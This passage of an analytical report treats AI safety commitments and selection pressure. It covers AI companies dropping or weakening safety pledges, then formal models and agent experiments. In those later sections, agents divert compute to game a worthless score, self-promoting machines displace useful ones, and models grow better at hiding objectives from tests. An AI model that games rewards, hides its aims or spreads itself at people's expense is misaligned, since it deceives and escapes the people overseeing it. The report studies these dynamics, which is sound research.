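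| The reason given | Which explanation the company will defend in public | Clients want faster filing |
| Whether rivals had moved first | Whether the company was following or leading | Yes, Birch never checked |

As with the deregulated industries, the list has to include commitments that companies kept. Two people should code each case separately, because it takes judgement to decide how much a commitment cost and why the company kept or dropped it.

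Conditional promises are easy to misjudge because their expected cost doesn't appear in a company's accounts. Suppose a company promises to stop development if its models become too dangerous, and stopping would cost it 20% of a year's revenue. If the chance of having to stop this year is 10%, the promise's expected cost is 2% of the year's revenue. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost rises to 10%, and the company may drop the promise before it has paid anything.

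The reason given is the least reliable of the five facts, because blaming rivals makes a company look reluctant instead of greedy. A useful test is whether the company would have made the same change without rivals. Ash would probably keep its checks if it didn't have to compete with Birch. But if its software had become more accurate than its accountants, it would cancel the checks anyway.

### Four commitments that companies dropped or weakened

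| Change | Rough cost of keeping the commitment | Reason given | Had rivals moved first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google removes its pledge not to build AI for weapons, February 2025 | Under 1% of revenue | Global competition over AI, which democracies should lead | Yes, OpenAI and Meta in 2024 |
| OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards, April 2025 | Nothing until a rival releases a risky system | A rival may release one without comparable safeguards | Partly, Anthropic had a similar clause |
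| OpenAI puts advertising in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Perhaps 10% of revenue | Advertising pays for wider free access | Partly, Microsoft had, Anthropic had not |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Nothing until it has to pause, then a large share of revenue | Stopping alone makes little sense if competitors carry on | Partly, OpenAI had loosened its own rules |

Google made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Later that year it withdrew from the bidding for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because the work might conflict with its new principles. The full contract would have brought in only about 0.7% of its parent company's yearly revenue. Google could easily afford to forgo that given its advertising profits, so a shortage of slack can't explain the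 change. The pledge may have become less useful to Google. In 2018 it calmed employees whom Google could not easily replace, but by 2025 the industry had been through years of layoffs and staff had less influence.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs, lets the company adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

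Suppose OpenAI tests each model for 60 days and a rival releases a similar one after 20. Under this clause, OpenAI could then cut its own tests to 21 days, but not to 19. If every developer adopted the clause, the least careful one would set the level for all of them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, which would show when it happened and makes this clause easier to track than most.

OpenAI broke no formal promise by putting ads in ChatGPT, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a last resort in 2024. It kept some limits when it began testing ads, such as a rule that ads must not influence answers. Meta earns roughly $50 a year from each of its daily users, nearly all of it from advertising. If OpenAI could earn a tenth of that from 800 million people, it would bring in $4 billion a year, or about 10% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI's losses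 are larger than its revenue, so the need for money explains this change better than the other three.

Anthropic promised in the same month to keep Claude free of advertising. But it sells mainly to businesses and developers, so the promise costs it far less than it would cost OpenAI. Whether companies keep their promises is weak evidence of their principles unless the costs are similar.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

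Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when investors valued the company at about $4 billion. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the only commitment in the policy that really bound the company was to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe.

Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that a revision in October 2024 replaced some numerical limits with descriptions. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week, and to 1.7 a year later. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic now publishes safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, along with regular risk reports and, in certain cases, reviews by outside experts.

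The new policy still describes a situation in which Anthropic would hold back. According to an anonymous blog post, *the trust*, this is when Anthropic is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is material. A company that is behind or level with its rivals can therefore carry on, however high it thinks the risk is.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense given what competitors were doing. *the trust* lists three official reasons for the change: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made the public case for safety harder to make; the political climate had turned against regulation; and the strictest requirements needed the whole industry to act together. It also attributes a fourth to Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, that the strict rule pressured teams to understate what their models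 could do. If so, the rule was damaging the measurements it depended on, which would be a reason to change it even without competitors.

Anthropic's accounts give an upper limit for what a pause would have cost. If a three-month pause early in 2026 had delayed all growth by three months, second-quarter revenue would have been the same as first-quarter revenue, which was $6.9 billion (60%) less than Anthropic actually made in the second quarter. The true loss would have been smaller, but even a tenth of that would be 6% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic dropped the promise while raising $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, when it had more money than ever but a pause would also have been more expensive than ever.

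### Costs that companies accepted

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at hacking and they could use it to secure their software. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, so Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A lead like this is a form of slack measured in months. A lead over the trend is not necessarily a lead over OpenAI, but few customers could have bought a model as good at hacking elsewhere during the delay.

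Fable 5 came with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. This should lose the company fewer sales than refusing those requests, because the customer still gets an answer. If 2% of requests went to the weaker model and its answers were worth half as much, customers would lose 1% of the product's value.

Anthropic also limited what a later version, Fable 5.2, learned about AI research. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports that Pietro Schirano, a user doing machine-learning research, was so annoyed with Claude that he built a tool to send its work to rival models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade such answers when Claude is in use but had limited some skills in training, such as writing kernels, the low-level code that AI chips run. Schirano's tool shows how quickly a company can lose business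 by keeping a costly value when the customer already has accounts with other suppliers, though one complaint can't show how many customers did the same. The limit may also benefit Anthropic, since it makes Claude less useful to anyone building a competing model.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, under which it can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Hosting evaluators costs very little relative to revenue. If the six people from METR took up $10 million of staff time a year, that would be less than 0.02% of Anthropic's revenue. The cost would be larger if they found a problem that delayed a model.

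The title of *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* fits most of these cases. The evaluators cost little, the Mythos delay was short, and Anthropic has dropped the promise that could have cost the most. But it has also accepted larger costs. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, which an executive told the Financial Times would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would be 4% of revenue, and it was still losing money. It also kept its limits on military use through the dispute with the Pentagon.

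### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes risks from both inadequate safety measures and its reputation for safety. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports the company's warning that models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes its warning that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

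Keeping models safe may also become harder. According to the filing, which Nolan quotes, Claude models increasingly perform Anthropic's research, "including our safety research". The models have also become better at hiding their objectives from some tests, so Anthropic may become less able to measure their alignment. Without that measurement, an evaluator can't tell how much it would cost to improve a model's alignment.

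Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that, of the measures for slowing down, Anthropic will host outside evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. He also finds that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Companies have a legal incentive to exaggerate dangers in a prospectus, since investors can sue over omitted risks, but self-improvement is also the plan that Anthropic is asking investors to fund. If Anthropic is right about its rivals, it has almost no slack to delay self-improvement, and its cash reserves can't make up for lost time.

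Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, investors may be surprised when it makes them. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted in June that shareholders would be angry if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic held back.

Shareholders would find it hard to act on that anger. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold a bare majority of the votes on most other matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

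This structure protects a costly value from outsiders, but not from the founders. It also would not have saved the promise to pause, because *the trust* dates the Trust's board majority to 14 April 2026, seven weeks after Anthropic dropped the promise.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement and Anthropic's answers

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

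The signatories include AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, whose model explains why contractors neglect quality that a contract can't specify, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures six days later.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the stock exchange the next day that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He had answered similar charges more fully in October, in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had listed nine complaints, including the new scaling policy, huge compute deals and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI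 laws.

Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and called the compute deals ordinary business. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. He also listed measures that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards, the Mythos delay, the refusal to sell to Chinese companies and support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety. He argued more broadly that a careful company has far more influence on others if it is among the leaders.

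Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. Amodei's list also doesn't answer the charge about self-improvement, because a company can adopt many costly safeguards and still race on what it considers most dangerous.

The statement is weak evidence about competition, because people signed it for very different reasons. It matters more as a sign that Anthropic may be recovering less of the cost of its values. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is losing allies who helped make it. If that makes Anthropic less appealing to the staff and customers who care most about safety, the net cost of its remaining commitments will rise.

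### Changed beliefs, politics and ambition

Anthropic apparently dropped the pause because Amodei's colleagues had changed their view of what a pause by one company could achieve, a view that depends on what rivals would do in the meantime. Amodei's later writing makes it unlikely that the company had come to think AI was less dangerous. In September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, because progress had sped up drastically since the summer.

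Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes Anthropic's call to slow AI development as marketing that protects the company's position, and notes that the heads of rival companies endorsed the call within hours. Endorsing a slowdown requires no sacrifice. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that only one of Amodei's three proposed steps, the embedded evaluators, was a commitment. Support for a common rule can be sincere or self-serving, as it was among the manufacturers who backed the Factory Acts.

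Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees and wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate, because he expects safe superintelligence to take many years of slower work and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei's new promise to stop is harder to check than the old one because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

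Politics partly explains why companies dropped commitments. Anthropic cited a political climate opposed to regulation, and Google cited rivalry between countries. But in the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it refused to lift its limits on military use for the Pentagon. A company acting mainly out of fear of the government would have given up those limits first.

Ambition is harder to rule out as a cause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that every loosening of the policy came at a higher valuation, the opposite of what one would expect if the cause were a lack of money. But a larger prize also makes rivals spend more, so rising valuations fit both ambition and competitive pressure.

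The new scaling policy offers a way to test whether competition or ambition stops Anthropic from holding back. Anthropic should hold back when it is clearly ahead if competition is the cause, but not if ambition is. Mythos is the only good test so far. Anthropic was ahead in hacking ability and delayed the model's general release by about two months, which slightly favours competition. But it delayed only the sale of a finished model, and has not yet shown that it would use a lead to slow the development of the next one.

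## Formal models of selection among AI agents

Selection could matter more for the values of AI agents than it has for AI companies' promises, because customers can run exact copies of an agent. Several recent models give very different results for what this selection would favour, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about who decides which agents to copy and how well those people can tell a good agent from a bad one.

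### When natural selection applies to AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AIs. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Bookkeeping agents would meet all three if some check their filings and others don't, if developers build each version from the previous one, and if customers run more copies of one kind than of another.

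The conditions imply that selection will act on AI agents, but not which traits it will favour. To predict those traits, Hendrycks argues that an agent with weaker rules has more options. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when that helps it. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be selfish, by which he means that they spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

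Extra options help an agent spread only if using them brings in more than it loses. For example, a rule against lying could spread if clients dropped every agent they caught lying.

### Breeding for docility

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from reproducing. A population is domesticated, rather than wild, when people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich think domestication is the better comparison for AI because developers and customers still decide which systems to build, release and run.

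Domestication does not guarantee safety, since some people breed dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason why competition between sellers must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete on their safety records, for example, and security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its workings are so obscure, but breeders changed animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

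One weakness of the comparison with domestication is that a breeder can see whether a dog bites, while a customer may never learn how an agent behaves in a rare emergency. Breeders also select for what they themselves want, just as drivers preferred lenient car inspectors. So domestication will protect a value only if the people who choose the agents want it and can observe it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. The quantity to track is therefore the share of running AI copies that no person or company decided to start. Boudry returned to the debate in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a response to a paper on evolvable AI by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry.

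### When helping people pays

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) quantify the conditions under which selection favours helpful AI. They model lineages, which are groups of AI instances that share weights or a training recipe. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In an ordinary generation, an instance earns enough resources to create a certain number of new instances. A self-directed instance uses all of these resources to make copies, while a helpful one uses a fraction *c* of them to provide a service to people.

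People can respond by paying for extra copies. They support a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they direct their support. The support is worth *B* times what an instance earns in an ordinary generation. Relative to those earnings, a helpful instance ends up with 1 − c + sB and a self-directed one with 1 + (1 − s)B. Lo and Zhao write r for 2s − 1, the difference between the two chances of support, and prove that selection favours lineages that always help if

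rB ≥ c

In the terms used for firms, the net cost of helping is c − rB, so the condition requires this to be zero or less. Suppose helping uses 30% of an instance's resources (c = 0.3) and support is worth 60% (B = 0.6).

| | s = 0.8 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| rB, to compare with c = 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Resources of a helpful instance | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Resources of a self-directed instance | 1.12 | 1.18 |

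Support passes the test only if accuracy is above 0.75, so it passes at 0.8 and fails at 0.7. If B were below 0.3, support would fail even with perfect accuracy.

Accuracy depends on the supporters' intentions and their information. Suppose a fund supports 90% of the AI systems it judges helpful and 10% of the others. If it misjudges one system in ten, s is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If it misjudges two in ten, s is 0.74, and the test fails. A customer that punishes a developer for its principles lowers s further. Lo and Zhao assume that s never falls below 0.5, so their model doesn't cover cases where most support goes to the less helpful systems.

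An AI system can benefit people greatly without gaining any advantage over its rivals. If its work makes everyone richer and they spend the money on all AI systems alike, its competitors share a benefit that its own lineage used resources to produce. In this case, s is 0.5 and r is zero.

### Helping as insurance

Good conduct can survive selection even if it is usually not rewarded. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give a simple example in *Alignment by Socialization*. Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, and only copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. A lineage whose copies all choose the task dies out the first time good conduct is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose good conduct, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

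In Lo and Zhao's model, the danger is a failure that hits every instance of a lineage at once, such as a flaw in shared weights or a loss of power. If people are more likely to restore helpful instances afterwards, a lineage can insure itself by having some of its instances help. Suppose people offer only restoration and no rewards in ordinary times. The share of helpful actions that selection favours is then

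p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

or zero if this comes out negative, and at most 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each generation, h_A is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, and h_H is people's capacity to restore it. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the restoration that self-directed instances receive by mistake, and the third subtracts what the lineage can do without people.

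With a 2% chance of failure, a cost of 10%, perfect accuracy and no self-repair, selection favours helping 20% of the time. At an accuracy of 0.9, that falls to 8%. Insurance also makes the cutoff in the earlier example slightly less sharp. With the same 2% chance of failure and no self-repair, Lo and Zhao's full formula gives a helpful share of zero at s = 0.70, 39% at 0.73 and 100% at 0.74. Predicting the result would therefore require measuring s to within a couple of percentage points.

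### How autonomy and growth remove the incentive

Helpfulness becomes less valuable as insurance when AI systems learn to recover from failure on their own. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, helping disappears once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can restore it, however accurately people direct their support. If self-repair also takes resources, the change is sudden. A lineage keeps spending on helpfulness while that gives more protection per unit of resources than self-repair, and once self-repair gives more, selection favours moving the whole budget there.

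Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed amount of AI capacity after a failure. As the AI population grows, each instance's share of that help shrinks. If a lineage's own capacity starts at 1% of what people can offer each instance, it reaches the one-fifth limit when the population has grown about twentyfold. If the population can keep growing without human help, the incentive eventually disappears for good.

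Rewards in ordinary times are more reliable. While rB is at least c, helping is worthwhile in every generation, however well a lineage can repair itself. But a fixed budget for rewards would be diluted in the same way. In the example with s = 0.8, B has to stay at 0.5 or more to pass the test, so the AI population could grow by only a fifth before a fixed budget became too small.

People may also stop directing their support. Evaluating AI systems takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from the helpful behaviour that evaluation encourages, those who leave the work to others do better than those who do it. The Staffordshire potters had the same problem with child labour and asked for a law to restrict it.

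Lo and Zhao also checked how often the incentive would be strong enough for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. Across 400,000 random combinations of assumptions, it was strong enough in 2.4% with no rewards in ordinary times and in 36.4% with B at 0.2. Nobody knows the realistic ranges for these assumptions, so the percentages aren't probabilities of survival, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Still, the comparison suggests that the size of well-directed rewards is one of the most useful things to measure. An estimator could measure the difference in new compute and revenue between models that pass independent safety evaluations and equally capable models that fail, then compare it with the cost of passing.

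### How long selection would take

Most of these results describe where a population ends up, but getting there may take a very long time. Lo and Zhao prove a version of the replicator formula that includes chance. A favoured type that starts at a fraction z of its rival's size needs, on average, a time of at least ln(1/z) divided by the gap between their growth rates to catch up.

In the earlier example with s = 0.8, the ratio of helpful to self-directed instances grows by about 5.4% in each ordinary generation. At that rate, helpful instances would need 56 generations to go from 5% of the population to half, or 28 years if a generation takes six months.

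Change can be much slower when mixed lineages compete. Lo and Zhao simulated three populations that had become helpful while people penalised self-directed behaviour and rewarded helpful behaviour, and then ended both policies. Helpful actions averaged at least 87% of the total in each population over the next 50 generations, although their long-run shares were 48%, 20% and 38%. The median time to get close to those shares was between 600 and 2,200 generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at six months per generation. Someone who surveyed these AI systems during the first 25 years would have found them helpful on average and might have wrongly concluded that the incentives were sound.

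Helping declines faster if people direct no support to lineages that help. If helping reduces a lineage's reproduction by 5% per generation, a lineage that always helps shrinks to about 8% of its initial size relative to a self-directed one within 50 generations. Even this faster decline takes decades, and developers will redesign their models many times in that period.

### Prices and diverted compute

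In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices make AI agents behave better. His model keeps the agents' aims fixed and does not include selection. Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of compute. The agent values the firm's profit, but also a score that is worthless to the owner, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent therefore diverts some of the compute to raising the score. In the terms used for firms, this diverted compute is a kind of absorbed slack that the agent controls.

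If A is the compute and b the part diverted, the agent maximises

m × profit(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

where m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, ψ is how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ determines how quickly extra diversion stops adding to it. The agent diverts compute until another unit would add as much to the score as it takes from expected profit.

When agents divert compute from useful work, the useful compute that remains becomes more valuable. With the numbers in Pinter's main illustration, if every agent halves its useful work, output falls by 13%, but the profit from one more unit of useful compute rises by 74%. The scarcity of useful compute alone would raise that profit by 59%. The rest of the rise comes from lower wages. Firms with less useful AI want fewer workers, so wages fall, and cheaper labour makes each unit of AI work more profitable. An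 agent that cares about profit therefore has a stronger reason to return to useful work.

This restraint depends on the agent caring about profit at all. An agent that valued only its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. Owners in the model also can't switch to an AI supplier whose agents divert less. Pinter suggests adding that choice in later work, which would introduce the kind of competition this report measures as exposure.

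### Why shared risk can produce two outcomes

Pinter assumes that diversion also endangers other firms, for instance when an agent's unauthorised actions disrupt systems that many companies use. As agents divert more compute in total, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely. Such a disaster reduces firms' profits but not the agents' scores. If agents expect widespread diversion, they expect firms to keep less profit, so useful work is worth less to the agents and they divert more.

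In Pinter's illustration, a disaster destroys 99% of output, and its probability rises steeply with diversion. Three levels of diversion are then consistent with agents' expectations. The other figures in the table follow from his formulas.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of a disaster | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Output before any disaster (no diversion = 100) | 99 | 92 | 66 |

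Only the low and high outcomes are stable. If agents at the middle level expected slightly more diversion, they would divert more still and move towards the high outcome. If they expected slightly less, they would move towards the low one. The same agents in the same economy could therefore settle at 3% or at 87%. If they cared about their scores about 18% more, the low outcome would disappear, leaving only the high one.

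The deciding quantity is how much extra diversion agents would add if they expected one more unit of it. Below 1, an outcome is stable, and above 1 it isn't. Pinter also proves that there is only one outcome if

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / 4(1 − γ) < 1

where ξ measures how fast the risk of disaster rises with diversion, ρ is the share of income that survives a disaster, and γ is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more useful compute. In the illustration the left side is 1.7, so the formula gives no guarantee.

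In this model, owners install too much compute because they ignore the risk it adds for others. In one example they choose 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people. All owners would gain if they cut back slightly together, but none gains by cutting back alone. Moving some spending from compute to checking the agents' work can also help. These results assume one industry. With two, Pinter finds cases where more compute in one industry reduces diversion overall.

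### What Pinter's numbers can show

Pinter asked AI models to estimate realistic values. The 12 responses came from models labelled Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. With their central estimates, agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of compute, and the chance of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Each case has only one outcome, and the left side of the formula never exceeds 0.02.

Pinter calls the low level of diversion "largely an input", because it comes from the models' estimates of how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk, which ranged from 1% to 6.5%. His model adds the effect of shared risk, which raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. So if diversion is already low and disasters are unlikely, the feedback between them is probably weak.

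It is still unknown whether real agents divert little. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a disaster was about 68% and 83%. One combination of values within a single response's ranges would allow three outcomes, as in the table, though no model proposed that combination. Pinter didn't ask about b₀ or γ, which also affect the answer. The twelve guesses also aren't independent, because the AI models were trained on much the same text.

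Companies could replace the guesses with measurements. They could compare what they asked their agents to do with what the agents used compute for, and then test whether the agents divert less compute when useful work counts for more in their rewards.

### AI that promotes itself

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, let selection act on the agents' aims and ask whether market prices can stop the spread of AI that favours its own kind. In their model, a machine is a computer whose program divides its output between copies of itself and goods for people. An efficient machine makes one copy, to replace itself, and turns everything else into goods. A self-promoting machine makes more copies and fewer goods. People still decide how much electricity each machine gets.

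If buyers know exactly how each machine behaves, prices can keep self-promoting machines from spreading, because those machines sell for nothing and firms give them less electricity. If buyers know nothing about how machines behave, every machine sells at the same price and gets the same electricity, so those that make more copies displace the rest. Ely and Szentes prove that the only stable result in this second case is an economy that makes nothing but machines.

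They prove the same result for any level of accuracy, short of perfect, with which buyers can measure a machine's behaviour. A slightly self-promoting machine contributes less than its price suggests, but buyers seldom notice. Suppose buyers' readings are off by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones. A machine that makes 1.01 copies of itself gives a suspiciously high reading only about 0.5% of the time. If buyers scrap all the copies whenever that happens, the machine still leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, copies per generation, while an efficient machine leaves exactly one.

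That advantage is tiny, and the theorem doesn't specify how long the takeover would take. At 0.5% per generation, self-promoting machines would need about 930 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. If the readings were ten times as accurate, the largest advantage a machine could gain this way would fall a hundredfold, and the same growth would take more than 90,000 generations. In the model, better measurement can't prevent the takeover, but it can delay it so long that it doesn't matter.

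The proof also works only if the chance of an error shrinks smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the same machine 5% of the time, and if they scrapped its copies, it would die out. Buyers in the model pay the same for every machine with a normal reading. Real buyers could pay less for doubtful machines, or average the readings from many copies of the same AI model, which is easy when the copies are identical.

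The quantity to measure is the error in buyers' estimates of an AI system's net contribution, which is what it contributes minus the resources it uses to spread itself. For example, an AI purchasing agent might recommend its own developer's services slightly too often. Nobody would notice this from a single purchase, but a company could compare thousands of the agent's recommendations with those of another developer's agent.

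## Experiments with AI agents under competition

Researchers can use the formal models to work out what selection would do under assumed rules. They can also build a small market, let AI agents go bankrupt in it, and see which ones remain.

### A market that charges for words

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936) for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. A new agent replaced any agent whose balance fell below zero. Claude wrote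 the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told how the market paid them or how well they had done, so they could not adapt. Any change had to come from selection or from rewriting the prompts. To separate these two effects, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition without money, where they removed two random agents each round and took the prompts from random survivors. Each condition had ten runs.

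| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Replacements per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |

The payment rules determine how much slack the agents had. In the token market, an agent that wrote 310 tokens lost 210 units a round, so its starting balance of 1,000 lasted less than five rounds. In the other market, an agent that was right 37% of the time could expect 315 in fines and lost 215 a round, so agents in both markets began under almost the same pressure. Agents that were fined for errors could make a profit by being right more than 80% of the time, and at 94% they earned 70 a round. Agents in the token market had to write fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit, which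 the average agent never did. At 160 tokens, it still lost 60 a round and would last about 17 rounds.

Accuracy was also expensive in the token market. The accurate agents in the first market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than the terse agents in the second. At 1 unit per token, those extra tokens cost 283% of revenue, whereas Ash's checks cost 2%. So the experiment shows that selection can remove something useful within 25 rounds, but not that it would remove a cheap value nearly as fast.

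### Correlated traits and the neutral control

The token market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. Accuracy fell because it is correlated with token use, so selection on one also changes the other. The two are correlated because Claude multiplies better when it writes out the steps. The correlation was 0.82 across 1,751 agents and almost as high, 0.78, in the neutral condition. Someone who had measured it in the neutral condition could have predicted the direction of the collapse before running the token market.

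A company could do the same before it puts agents under pressure to save compute, by generating many variants of an agent, measuring how much compute each one uses, and checking whether those that use less are also less honest or less careful. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a pair of traits they already knew to be linked. Other links are harder to guess. For example, when researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to misbehave in unrelated ways.

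Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs this could be chance. Claude may tend to add advice about careful work when it rewrites a prompt. Without this control, the whole rise to 94% would have seemed to come from the market. The collapse in accuracy in the token market is stronger evidence of selection, because that tendency would have raised accuracy.

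In eight of the ten token-market runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Any other habit in that founder's prompt could have spread along with its brevity, whether or not the habit saved tokens.

### Which principles last when sharing is expensive

No agent in that experiment held accuracy as a principle. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) compares different wordings of an instruction that gives agents a value that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The game has 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model makes their decisions. Each round pairs every barley farm with a hops farm, and both must agree to trade before they can make beer. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms close every round. The more beer a farm has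 invested, the better its chance of winning each new farm, which inherits the winner's "constitution", a list of up to ten written principles.

A farm that gives away half its beer invests half as much as a selfish one. If one selfish farm appeared among 99 that shared half, its descendants would multiply about 1.4-fold in the first round and make up half the farms after about 14, ignoring luck.

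Chassang started each set of ten runs with every agent using the same constitution. All four constitutions required farms to return at least half their beer to humans, but the fourth lowered this minimum to 30% if the trading partner did not share. Results are totals over 100 rounds.

| Constitution | Rule about trade | Share of beer to humans | Beer to humans | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
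| Altruist | None | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | Refuse partners who don't commit to sharing 40% | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
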